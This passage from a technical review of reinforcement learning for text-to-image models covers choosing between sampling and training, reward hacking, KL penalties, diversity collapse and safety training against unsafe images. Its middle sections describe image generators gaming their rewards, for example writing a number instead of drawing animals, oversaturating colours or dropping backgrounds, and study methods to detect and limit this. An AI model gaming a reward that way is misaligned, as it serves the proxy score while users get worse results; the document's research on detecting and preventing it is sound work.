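Unlocking comes from other prompts, because all prompts share the same weights. If phrases such as "left of" have little effect on the base model's images, many prompts fail for the same reason. Successes on the easier prompts then correct a fault that also affects the harder ones. Black and colleagues had seen something similar with their dolphin on a bike. The explanation requires enough position prompts in training, and they made up 41% of the training samples. Zhang and Liu tested the explanation only through its predictions and did not measure whether updates from different prompts change the weights in similar directions.

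If a failure stems from how the model interprets a particular word, other prompts shouldn't help correct it, and the KL penalty should preserve the original interpretation. Zhang and Liu tested this prediction on a public Flow-GRPO model trained without the penalty. The base model draws "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear and marks wrong. The model trained with the penalty still failed on all 32 images, while the one trained without it drew an animal and passed on all 32. For "a brown orange", the number of passing images rose from 0 to 31.

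Without the penalty, every image took on the same pale background, and success rates on ten prompts fell more than 10 percentage points below the base model's, compared with one prompt for the model trained with the penalty. On "a white sandwich", the base model succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts, the model trained with the penalty in 27, and the model trained without it in 1. The large gain on position appeared with or without the penalty.

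In a second experiment, Zhang and Liu trained their own LoRAs on prompts that used only 60 of GenEval's 80 objects. A run on all skills with 14,000 images produced a small gain, about the same as from one extra attempt, and almost no progress on prompts the base model had never solved. The table shows the success rate of a second run, trained only on position prompts, on those position prompts that the base model had never solved in 32 attempts.

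| Images generated in training | Both objects in training | At least one object held out |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 3% | 2% |
| 44,000 | 14% | 5% |
| 64,000 | 23% | 7% |
| 78,000 | 45% | 13% |
| 95,000 | 41% | 13% |

Sharpening came first, followed by unlocking, which occurred mostly for objects that the model had been trained to place. Whether the exact prompt had appeared in training made no measurable difference. An early rise in the reward is therefore weak evidence that the model is learning to do something new. This was a single run on one GPU, and it ended well below the public model's results, so the gap for unfamiliar objects might close with more training.

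### Other judges and harder prompts

The main results come from one base model and one training algorithm. The detector used to measure success also provided the reward for Flow-GRPO and serves as the perfect picker in pass@k. By this measure, choosing among 8 base images recovers 90% of the training gain on the five skills other than position and 41% on position. A deployed system would have to use an imperfect picker, and its users would judge the result by eye.

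Bhatnagar tested those conditions with 398 new prompts in the style of GenEval. A vision-language model picked one of the base model's images, and three people labelled images without knowing which model had made them. The table shows the success rate of the chosen base image minus that of one Flow-GRPO image, in percentage points.

| Who chose the base image | Prompts without a position | Prompts with a position |
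|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, from 16 (first check) | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, from 16 (second check) | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion-parameter model, from 16 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| A person, from up to 8 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

Human judges thus confirmed the division Zhang and Liu found, at least for this base model. The last row may slightly favour the base model, because one person looked through its images in sequence. FLUX.1-dev showed a similar overall gap, but only automatic judges checked that result.

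The automatic judges were wrong in opposite directions. Over all prompts in the first check, people rated best-of-16 as 5.5 points worse than a single image from the trained model. A detector-based judge measured a gap of 10.8 points because it rejected more of the base model's correct images. A vision-language judge put best-of-16 slightly ahead because it tended to accept the same wrong images as the picker. A developer who relies on either judge alone could make the wrong decision.

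Training can also have a drawback when the developer plans to select among the trained model's images. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, compared models on GenEval2, whose prompts combine more requirements than the GenEval prompts used in training. They scored each image from 0 to 1 and used the same score to pick the best image.

| Model | Single image | Best of 16 | Best of 128 |
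|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.180 | 0.498 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.235 | 0.507 | 0.666 |
| QUPO | 0.229 | 0.533 | 0.700 |

The base model overtakes Flow-GRPO when the best image is chosen from about 32. With that many images, only the top few percent of a model's output matters, and training had improved typical images but made the rare best ones worse. Wang and Ying's remedy, QUPO, rewards images for raising the expected best score of groups of up to 16, and it kept its lead throughout.

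The pattern differs for other rewards. The model trained on text rendering stayed ahead, but its lead shrank as $n$ grew. The model trained on PickScore kept a roughly constant lead as measured by HPS v2, so extra samples helped both models about equally.

### Deciding whether to train

A developer can settle much of the question before training:

1. Collect about 100 prompts for each skill that matters, and generate 32 images per prompt with the base model. At the speed Bhatnagar measured, this takes about 1.6 hours per skill on one A100.
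2. Score the images and compute pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 separately for each skill. Have people check a sample of the verdicts, and draw more images for prompts without a success.
3. If pass@8 is high enough, test a real picker and have people judge the images it selects. If it often misses correct images, try a better picker before training the generator.
4. If many prompts never succeed, look at the failures. Training is promising if they share a cause and similar prompts sometimes succeed. If they depend on one word, the judge may be at fault, or rewording the prompt may be enough.
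5. Compare the costs. If training takes $H$ GPU-hours, an image takes $g$ seconds and the picker takes $s$ seconds per image, training pays for itself after
$$M = \frac{3600\,H}{n(g+s)-g}$$
prompts. At $n = 16$, Bhatnagar's timings give about 134,000 prompts per 1,000 GPU-hours. Above that number, training can be worthwhile even if it only sharpens the model. Below it, selection is cheaper, provided it reaches the required quality.
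6. If training still looks worthwhile, begin with a short run that includes many prompts for the weak skill and the objects users are likely to request, but hold a few objects out. Track success on prompts the base model never solved as well as the average reward. In Zhang and Liu's run, clear progress on these prompts appeared only after 44,000 images, so a flat result before then is not a reason to stop.

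## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

A reward stands in for what people want from a picture, and training can raise the reward while the pictures get worse. This is reward hacking. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a formal definition. Let $r$ be the reward in training and $r_{\text{true}}$ the score that people's full judgement would give. The reward $r$ is hackable if some model $p$ that maximises its average satisfies

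$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r_{\text{true}}(x)] < \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[r_{\text{true}}(x)] ,$$

so that perfect training on $r$ would leave users worse off than no training at all.

Nobody can measure $r_{\text{true}}$ for every image, and real runs stop long before the maximum. The definition also compares only with the reference model. If a run improves the pictures for 500 steps and loses half of that gain over the next 500, the final model still beats the reference model, but the developer should have stopped at step 500. The useful warning sign during training is therefore the point where independent measures of quality start to fall while the reward keeps rising.

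### What hacked images look like

In an early case, Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on prompts asking for a certain number of animals, with LLaVA as the judge. The model began to write something resembling the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals, and LLaVA accepted it.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards: HPS v2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model called ORM that judges whether an image matches its prompt, and a combination of HPS v2 and Grounding DINO. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of by denoising, for about 3,000 steps on each reward. They tracked each run with eight metrics, most of which were not used as rewards in that run.

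Each reward improved its own kind of metric and worsened others. Training on the detector or ORM lowered the scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality, and the pictures became plain scenes with the object in the centre. Training on HPS v2 raised the aesthetics score but lowered both measures of fidelity to the prompt. Colours became vivid and then oversaturated, and the metrics collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on the combination brought steadier improvement, but the images were still oversaturated. With every reward, the model drew malformed objects and bodies, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

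Diffusion and flow-matching models show similar signs of reward hacking. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that images repeated styles and colours under preference rewards and lacked backgrounds under GenEval. When He and colleagues rewarded correct spelling, they got noisy images with blurred backgrounds. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, examined 205 failures of a trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter model. They found two recurring faults, which were garbled text that the prompt hadn't requested and photorealism where the prompt asked for an illustration.

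### Why malformed objects get through

Hong and colleagues tested whether rewards are lower for images with such faults. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt, and scored both images. They counted a tie as half correct when calculating accuracy.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
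| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION aesthetics | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (vision-language judge) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The detector and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of the pairs, since a malformed dog still counts as a dog. Their scores therefore give training no signal to avoid the flaw. MANIQA and the aesthetics predictor are worse, because they scored the flawed image above the clean one more often than the reverse.

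Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. It uses a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability that the model answers "no". They optimised only the wording of the question, not the model's weights. A program collects examples that the model judged wrongly, uses a language model to generate better wordings, and keeps those that best separate about 200 labelled images. The final wording includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward leads the table partly because it is the only reward designed for this distinction.

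Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added. The table gives the scores GPT-4o assigned on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, without and with ArtifactReward. The base model scored 0.355 for realism and 0.379 for aesthetics. T2I-R1 is an existing recipe that combines four rewards, including HPS v2.

| Main reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
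|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 |
| HPS v2 and Grounding DINO | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.337 → 0.344 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 |

Realism rose in every case. The aesthetics score fell only where HPS v2 was part of the reward, and Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour. Because GPT-4o did the scoring, it is unclear whether users would also prefer the more exaggerated colour.

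In the larger, 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, training on HPS v2 alone made the model worse than the base model, as scored by GPT-4o. Realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 and the weighted overall score from 0.469 to 0.451. With ArtifactReward, realism rose to 0.661 and the overall score to 0.488.

### The KL penalty

The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which preserved image quality at a similar reward in the Flow-GRPO runs by Liu and colleagues. In the runs by Liang and colleagues, however, the penalty mostly delayed the hacking. Judging by the look of the images, they found similar hacking in models with and without the penalty once the models had reached similar rewards.

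Measurements by He and colleagues support part of each view. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, then scored it on measures not used in training. They measured diversity as the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, using features from the vision network DINOv3.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetics | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
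| None | | 0.63 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

After 1,200 steps, the penalised model nearly matched the unpenalised one on GenEval and scored far higher on HPSv3, so the penalty did more than delay the damage. But both held-out quality scores had fallen since step 400, and diversity was low throughout, so penalised runs still need monitoring.

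The penalty also makes it harder for a model to learn something new. He and colleagues trained the same base model, this time with GRPO, to draw up to nine objects and then asked it for ten. The success rate was 28% without a penalty, 27% with a weight of 0.01 and 9% with a weight of 0.04. A mild penalty can cause little or no loss in performance. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a weight of 0.001 reduced early hacking of the auxiliary rewards on a FLUX.2 model and slightly improved its final GenEval2 score. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports that a weight of 0.01 improved most unseen rewards when the model trained on GenEval.

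According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), DDRL instead anchors the model to real images by penalising the divergence from their distribution to the model's. This amounts to continuing the pretraining objective alongside the reward, so the developer needs good real images.

### Stopping early

Early stopping takes no extra work to implement, and it works if the reward improves the images before it starts to damage them. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained only on CLIP similarity. After 200 steps, CLIP similarity had risen by 3.4%, while HPS and another human-preference score had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, the gain was 7.3%, but the two preference scores had dropped by 2.8% and 4.4%. Stopping at step 200 would have kept almost half the gain with almost no loss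 in the preference scores.

Some runs have no such safe period. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone, and a judge preferred the base model's images from the first checkpoint they tested. Using a preference model trained on about 5 million human votes as the reward did little better, with a best win rate of 50.7% over the base model. Fidelity to the prompt kept falling in both runs.

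To choose a checkpoint, Ban and colleagues saved the model every 30 epochs up to 150. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare each checkpoint's images with the base model's on 1,000 prompts not used in training, showing each pair in both orders. When they repeated the comparison with GPT-5.4, the win rates were up to about 10 percentage points higher or lower. A checkpoint's lead may therefore partly reflect one judge's preferences, so a second judge or a panel of people should confirm the choice.

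### Several rewards together

A shortcut that raises one reward often lowers another, so training on several rewards together reduces the gain from shortcuts. When Liang and colleagues added HPS v2.1 to GenEval, the backgrounds that had disappeared under GenEval alone returned. With enough training, however, shortcuts still dominated.

Training on several rewards at once slows progress on each one. In runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the GenEval score was 0.976 when training used only that reward and 0.924 when it also used CLIP similarity and HPS v2.1. The HPS v2.1 score was 0.364 when training used only HPS v2.1 and 0.313 when it used all three rewards. Part of this loss comes from dividing the training prompts among three tasks.

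How a developer combines rewards also matters. Ban and colleagues started with a preference model and a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt, such as whether a requested object is present. The checklist led the image generator to add objects that weren't requested, because extra objects can make the requested content easier to recognise. For a prompt about toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a teacup, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

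They therefore added questions about unrequested content. Applying these questions to every prompt removed harmless background detail, and the model's win rate against the base model was 60.5%. The win rate rose to 64.2% when the questions applied only to prompts that leave little room for additions.

For garbled writing and unwanted photorealism, they built detectors that act as a veto. If $z$ is the normalised preference reward and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, training uses

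$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0) .$$

Under the veto, an image with $z = 1.2$ and garbled text gets a reward of 0, while one with $z = -0.5$ keeps −0.5. Avoiding the fault adds no reward by itself, so the model can't raise its reward just by passing the detector. The veto had a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 52.6% when the detectors were added as an ordinary reward.

The veto didn't improve on the 64.2% scored by the model without detectors, although more of the veto model's wins came from clean text and fidelity to the prompt. Averaging the LoRA updates of those two models gave 66.0%. In blind votes by users of the Arena website, the averaged model scored 1,202, against 1,133 for the base model. Ban and colleagues used one random seed, so small differences between their variants may be due to chance.

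Ba and colleagues argue that weighted sums of rewards cause hacking because they train toward one fixed target for all prompts, ignoring how much reward is achievable for each. This can't be the whole explanation, because a constant target disappears from the gradient of the loss they criticise. Their alternative does change the training, since it moves each image toward the best combinations of scores found for the same prompt. For rewards that are easy to exploit, they collect these combinations before training starts, which sets a realistic limit. They also use a vision-language model to check for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, it removes the responsible reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

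### Penalising only suspicious images

He and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is needed only where the reward is wrong. Their method, GARDO, looks for images that do much better on the trained reward than on others. For each image in a batch, let $w_r$ be the share of the batch it beats on the trained reward, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ the shares it beats on the aesthetics predictor and ImageReward. Its suspicion score is

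$$U = w_r - \frac{w_1 + w_2}{2} .$$

Suppose an image of a shop sign beats 95% of the batch on spelling, 10% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives $U = 0.95 - 0.15 = 0.80$. The method penalizes only the most suspicious 10% or so of images, and it raises this share when suspicion grows and lowers it when suspicion falls.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one whenever the two drift too far apart, and at least once every 100 updates. To preserve variety, it multiplies each image's advantage, if positive, by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

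The table shows the result of 2,000 steps of training on GenEval with GRPO.

| Training | GenEval | Aesthetics | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 4.91 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every image, no division | 0.81 | 5.15 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 5.01 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
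| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned the task as fast as the unpenalised model and avoided most of the damage. Its HPSv3 score was still below the base model's, so it reduced reward hacking without removing it. In the test with ten objects, it succeeded 38% of the time, more often than any other variant.

Removing the division by the group's standard deviation, a one-line code change, helped slightly. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) likewise attributes hacking partly to this division.

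GARDO's weak point is its choice of auxiliary rewards. The aesthetics predictor scored the flawed image higher in most of Hong and colleagues' pairs, so the method will probably miss many malformed bodies. A developer could add an artefact judge to the auxiliary rewards. Replacing the reference model also removes the fixed limit on drift. When He and colleagues extended a spelling run from 600 to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but most of the unseen scores fell slightly.

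### Diversity collapse

Without a KL penalty, training pushes the model toward a single image per prompt, even if the reward is perfect. AlignProp with full backpropagation collapsed in this way. A user who asks for four images then gets four copies of the same image, even if that image is excellent. Diversity collapse is a separate failure from reward hacking, and a quality score can't detect it.

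*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the KL penalty offers limited protection. Training computes the penalty on images the current model generates, so once a style disappears from those images, no signal remains to bring it back.

To measure diversity, generate $n$ images from different noise seeds for each of a fixed set of prompts, and average the distance between all pairs:

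$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j) .$$

The distance $d$ can come from CLIP, DINOv3 or DreamSim, a network built to match human judgements of similarity. The Vendi score instead estimates the number of effectively different images. It takes the matrix of similarities between the images, with ones on the diagonal, divides it by $n$ and computes

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

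from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The result is 1 if all the images are the same and $n$ if they have nothing in common. Recall estimates how much of the base model's range the trained model still covers.

Liu, Li and colleagues applied these measures to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training it on PickScore, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Training | PickScore (rescaled) | DreamSim distance | Vendi score | Recall |
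|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 0.647 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.735 | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.08 |
| GARDO | 0.854 | 0.444 | 43.1 | 0.14 |
| DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.17 |

The KL penalty recovered little of the lost diversity. GARDO lost nearly a third of the base model's DreamSim distance, although it had exceeded the base model's diversity in He and colleagues' own test. That test used a different reward and measured diversity with the same DINOv3 features that GARDO trains on. Developers who train on one measure of diversity should therefore evaluate with another.

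DRIFT, a method from Liu, Li and colleagues, generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on the half with the closest scores, which excludes extreme scores. During training it adds noise to the encoded prompt, mostly in the early steps that determine the layout. It also rewards each image for differing from the others in its group.

DRIFT presents a proof that its diversity bonus leaves the best possible model unchanged. But over a whole generation path, the bonus adds up to the diversity of the finished image, so it acts as a second reward, and weighting it too heavily slowed the gain in PickScore. DRIFT also needs more compute and still loses over a quarter of the DreamSim distance.

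Broken or noisy images can look diverse, so a diversity score means little unless the reward is also reported. *iADD* (2026) therefore compares the diversity of methods at equal reward, and their rewards at equal diversity. In this comparison, KL regularisation reduced reward hacking but performed worse than the paper's own method, which has no KL penalty.

### What to log and when to stop

A developer should record five things at every checkpoint, using the same prompts and noise seeds each time:

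- **The trained reward.** If it has several parts, plot each one, because a rising total can hide a falling component.
- **At least one unseen reward of a different kind.** A run on a detector needs a preference score such as HPSv3, and a run on a preference model needs a test of fidelity such as GenEval. An artefact judge is useful for both. Averages can mislead, so Ba and colleagues also count the images that beat the base model's on every reward at once. With four rewards, only 17% of their own method's images did.
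- **Distance from the reference model.** The squared velocity difference on a fixed set of noised images is enough. If the method replaces its reference model, keep measuring from the original base model.
- **Diversity.** Use a measure that isn't part of the reward.
- **A fixed set of images for people to inspect.** Render them with the sampler and resolution that users will get, since the ten-step images of many training runs are too rough to judge.

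Inspection should include counting any feature that seems to be spreading across the generated images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, trained a generator on a critic's rewritten prompts instead of a reward, and deliberately biased the critic toward sunsets. The share of sunset images rose from 2.2% to over 80%. Counting reveals such a change even if every picture is attractive and the quality scores don't fall.

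The developer should stop the run when the trained reward is still rising but a reward not used in training has fallen from its peak at two checkpoints in a row, and people agree that the newer images are worse. The fall has to exceed the measurement noise. In Ban and colleagues' tests, win rates measured on 1,000 prompts had a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The developer should then go back to the checkpoint where the unused reward peaked, because further training on the same reward is likely to repeat the damage.

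Before training, the developer should set a separate minimum for diversity, based on how many different images users expect from one prompt. If diversity falls below that minimum, the run should stop even if every quality score is still improving. Learning anything new moves a model away from the reference model, so a growing distance alone is not a reason to stop. If the distance grows quickly while the held-out scores stay flat, the developer should inspect the images before continuing.

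## Training a generator to avoid unsafe images

The methods above raise the average score of a model's images. Safety training instead tries to make certain outputs very rare, which changes both training and testing. Subtracting a penalty $P$ from the reward for every unsafe image multiplies the odds of drawing such an image by $e^{-P/\alpha}$ at the KL-regularised optimum. If a prompt leads to an unsafe image half the time, reducing that rate to one in 10,000 takes a penalty of about $9.2\alpha$, and no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

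Low rates of unsafe images are also hard to confirm. If a developer generates $n$ images and finds none unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 images without a failure and a detector that misses no unsafe image. Researchers therefore mostly test on prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, such as the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark. Failure rates measured this way don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

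What counts as unsafe depends on a policy, and every automatic detector has one built in. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, while Q16, a classifier based on CLIP, checks for inappropriate content more broadly. In one test of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, NudeNet found 646 body parts, more than half of them feet, bellies and armpits. That count would probably concern the developer of a children's app more than the developer of a swimwear catalogue.

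A safety score also doesn't measure whether an image is useful. A model could score well by answering every prompt with a black rectangle or a bowl of fruit, so any safety reward needs a second term that keeps the model drawing what people legitimately ask for.

### Where a developer can act

There are five places to intervene, from the training data to the finished product:

- The training data, although filters miss some unsafe material, as the abuse images in LAION-5B showed.
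- The text encoder, which turns the prompt into the vectors that guide the generator. A developer can retrain it so that unsafe prompts produce harmless vectors.
- The generator's weights, through preference pairs or reinforcement learning.
- The sampling process, where a correction at each denoising step can steer the image away from unsafe content.
- Filters and prompt rewriting around the model, which leave the model itself unchanged.

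Some methods need little or no training of the generator. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, add a fixed vector to the text encoder's internal state during image generation. They compute the vector in a separate language model, as the average difference between its internal states for 1,000 safe prompts and for their unsafe counterparts. A simple mapping, fitted only on harmless prompts, converts the vector for use in the image generator's encoder. They report that the converted vector works about as well as one computed from unsafe prompts in that encoder.

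Rewriting the prompt is another option, although a harmless-looking prompt can still produce an unsafe image. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) therefore show the image to a vision-language model, which either keeps it or rewrites the prompt for another attempt. After supervised training, with up to three rewrites, detectors flagged 31% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made for unsafe prompts, compared with 38% for a rewriter that saw only the text.

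### Preference pairs of safe and unsafe images

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, applied Diffusion-DPO to safety. Human annotators would have to look at a great deal of disturbing material to label such pairs, so the method creates them automatically:

1. A language model writes an unsafe prompt $c_u$ for each of 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence, hate and sexual content. It writes many prompts per concept.
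2. The language model removes the unsafe element and changes as little else as possible, which gives a safe prompt $c_s$.
3. The generator that is to be trained draws both prompts, giving an unsafe image $x_u$ and a similar safe image $x_s$.

This produced 23,690 pairs of prompts, of which 15,690 went into training. The loss applies the DPO loss twice to each pair of images, with the safe image as the preferred one both times:

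$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(x_s, x_u \mid c_u) + L_{\text{DPO}}(x_s, x_u \mid c_s) .$$

The first term trains the model to generate the safe image when given the unsafe prompt. On its own, this would also train the model to ignore its prompts. The second term counteracts that by training the model to generate the same safe image when given the prompt that describes it.

Language models usually learn to refuse unsafe requests, and the closest equivalent for an image generator is a blank picture. Liu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to compare several choices for the preferred image. The unsafe rate is how often the detectors flag images generated from unsafe test prompts. The other two columns measure image quality and how well images match their prompts, both on ordinary captions.

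| Preferred image for an unsafe prompt | Unsafe rate | Fréchet inception distance | CLIP similarity (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Black image | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Unsafe image with a warning sign on top | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Matching safe image | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The black image was the worst choice on every measure. It differs from the unsafe image in everything, whereas a matching safe image differs mainly in the unsafe element, so the loss can target that element. Removing the second term of the loss raised the unsafe rate from 0.07 to 0.16 and made images match ordinary prompts less closely.

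One LoRA trained on all seven categories did less well than expected, with unsafe rates of 0.16 to 0.22 across categories. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one LoRA per category and merged them. They ran 100 unsafe prompts through all seven and, for each unit of the network, kept the version that most often had the strongest response. The merged LoRA lowered the unsafe rate to 0.09 or below in every category. Each category's LoRA took about two hours to train on one GPU for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and about 18 hours for SDXL.

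The unsafe rate fell less on two sets of prompts written by people, from 0.36 to 0.11 on I2P and from 0.52 to 0.16 on the other. These figures are a better guide than the 0.07, because the same language model wrote both the training prompts and the test prompts used to measure the 0.07.

### A safety reward for reinforcement learning

AlignGuard uses pairs fixed before training starts, but Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeDiffusion-R1* that a model should be corrected on the images it currently makes, so they train Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO. Choosing a reward is difficult because preference models such as HPS v2 often score an unsafe image higher than a safe one.

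Their solution keeps HPS v2 but changes the text vector that it compares with the image's vector. The team averages the vectors of some safe descriptions, subtracts the average for some unsafe ones, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a safety direction $v$. If a prompt's vector $z_c$ points away from $v$, so that $z_c\cdot v<0$, the method treats the prompt as unsafe and shifts its vector:

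$$z_c' = \frac{z_c+\lambda v}{\|z_c+\lambda v\|}, \qquad r(x,c) = z_x\cdot z_c' ,$$

where $z_x$ is the image's vector and $\lambda = 0.5$. Safe prompts keep their original vectors.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate measures safety, the second measures everything else in the scene, and an unsafe prompt has the vector $(-0.4, 0.92)$. The shift changes this vector to about $(0.11, 0.99)$. This lowers the reward for an image that depicts the prompt exactly from 1.00 to 0.87. It also raises the reward for a safe image of the same scene, with the vector $(0.10, 0.99)$, from 0.87 to 1.00, so training favours the safe version. An unrelated safe image would score low on the second coordinate and gain little.

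Training used about 1,900 prompts aimed at nudity and 7,100 harmless prompts in the style of GenEval. On I2P, NudeNet's detections fell from 646 to 31, and the share of images that Q16 classified as inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 18.07%. Violent images also became rarer, although the unsafe training prompts concerned only nudity. A variant without safe descriptions in its reward had 15 detections, but Q16 classified 33.43% of its images as inappropriate. The paper's abstract reports the 15 detections alongside the 18.07%, which may give the impression that one model achieved both.

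The GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Much of this gain comes from the GenEval-style prompts, since a model trained only on the nudity prompts reached 44.12%. The Fréchet inception distance on ordinary captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated images and consider the measure a poor guide to visible quality. A drift toward the style that HPS v2 scores highly could also explain it, because training with that reward has exaggerated colours in other runs.

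They also tried a simpler reward, the CLIP score multiplied by −1, on unsafe prompts alone. The average unsafe score dropped from 0.99 to 0.018, but the Fréchet inception distance rose from 90.91 to 167.49 on their test, because any picture that doesn't resemble the prompt earns a high reward. Training with the shifted text vector and the harmless prompts gave an unsafe score of 0.002 and a distance of 98.52.

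### Correcting a frozen generator during sampling

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) trains a small network, the controller, to adjust the noise prediction while the image forms. The generator's weights stay fixed, whereas both previous methods change them. The controller has about 0.8 million weights, compared with some 800 million in Stable Diffusion.

At a controlled step, the generator makes three noise predictions, using an empty prompt, the user's prompt, and a prompt that names unsafe concepts. Subtracting the first prediction from the other two gives a prompt direction and an unsafe direction. The method compares these entry by entry to compute a correction $d_t$. The correction is zero where the two directions have opposite signs or the unsafe entry is smaller than 0.05. Elsewhere, it is the smaller of the two values. For example, if an entry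 is 0.30 in the prompt direction and 0.20 in the unsafe direction, the correction is 0.20. If the unsafe value is −0.20 instead, the correction is zero because the prompt doesn't move that entry toward unsafe content.

The generator then continues with

$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon_t - 3\,a_t\,d_t ,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the usual guided prediction. The controller's only decision is the strength $a_t$, between 0 and 1. With 50 sampling steps, it makes this decision every fifth step.

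To choose well, it needs to know whether the unfinished image is becoming unsafe. Decoding the image and calling outside detectors each time would be slow, so Han and Lee trained another small network to predict the detectors' verdict directly from the latent. The detectors were NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. The reward at each controlled step is

$$r_t = w_1(t)\,(s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}) - w_2\,a_t^2 - w_3\,\|x_t - x_t^{\text{base}}\|^2 .$$

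The first term rewards a drop in the predicted unsafe score $s$, and its weight grows toward the end of generation, when the prediction is more reliable. The second term discourages needless intervention. The third keeps the latent close to $x_t^{\text{base}}$, the latent the generator would have produced by itself. A further reward for the finished image equals its aesthetics score, minus its unsafe score, plus half its CLIP similarity to the prompt.

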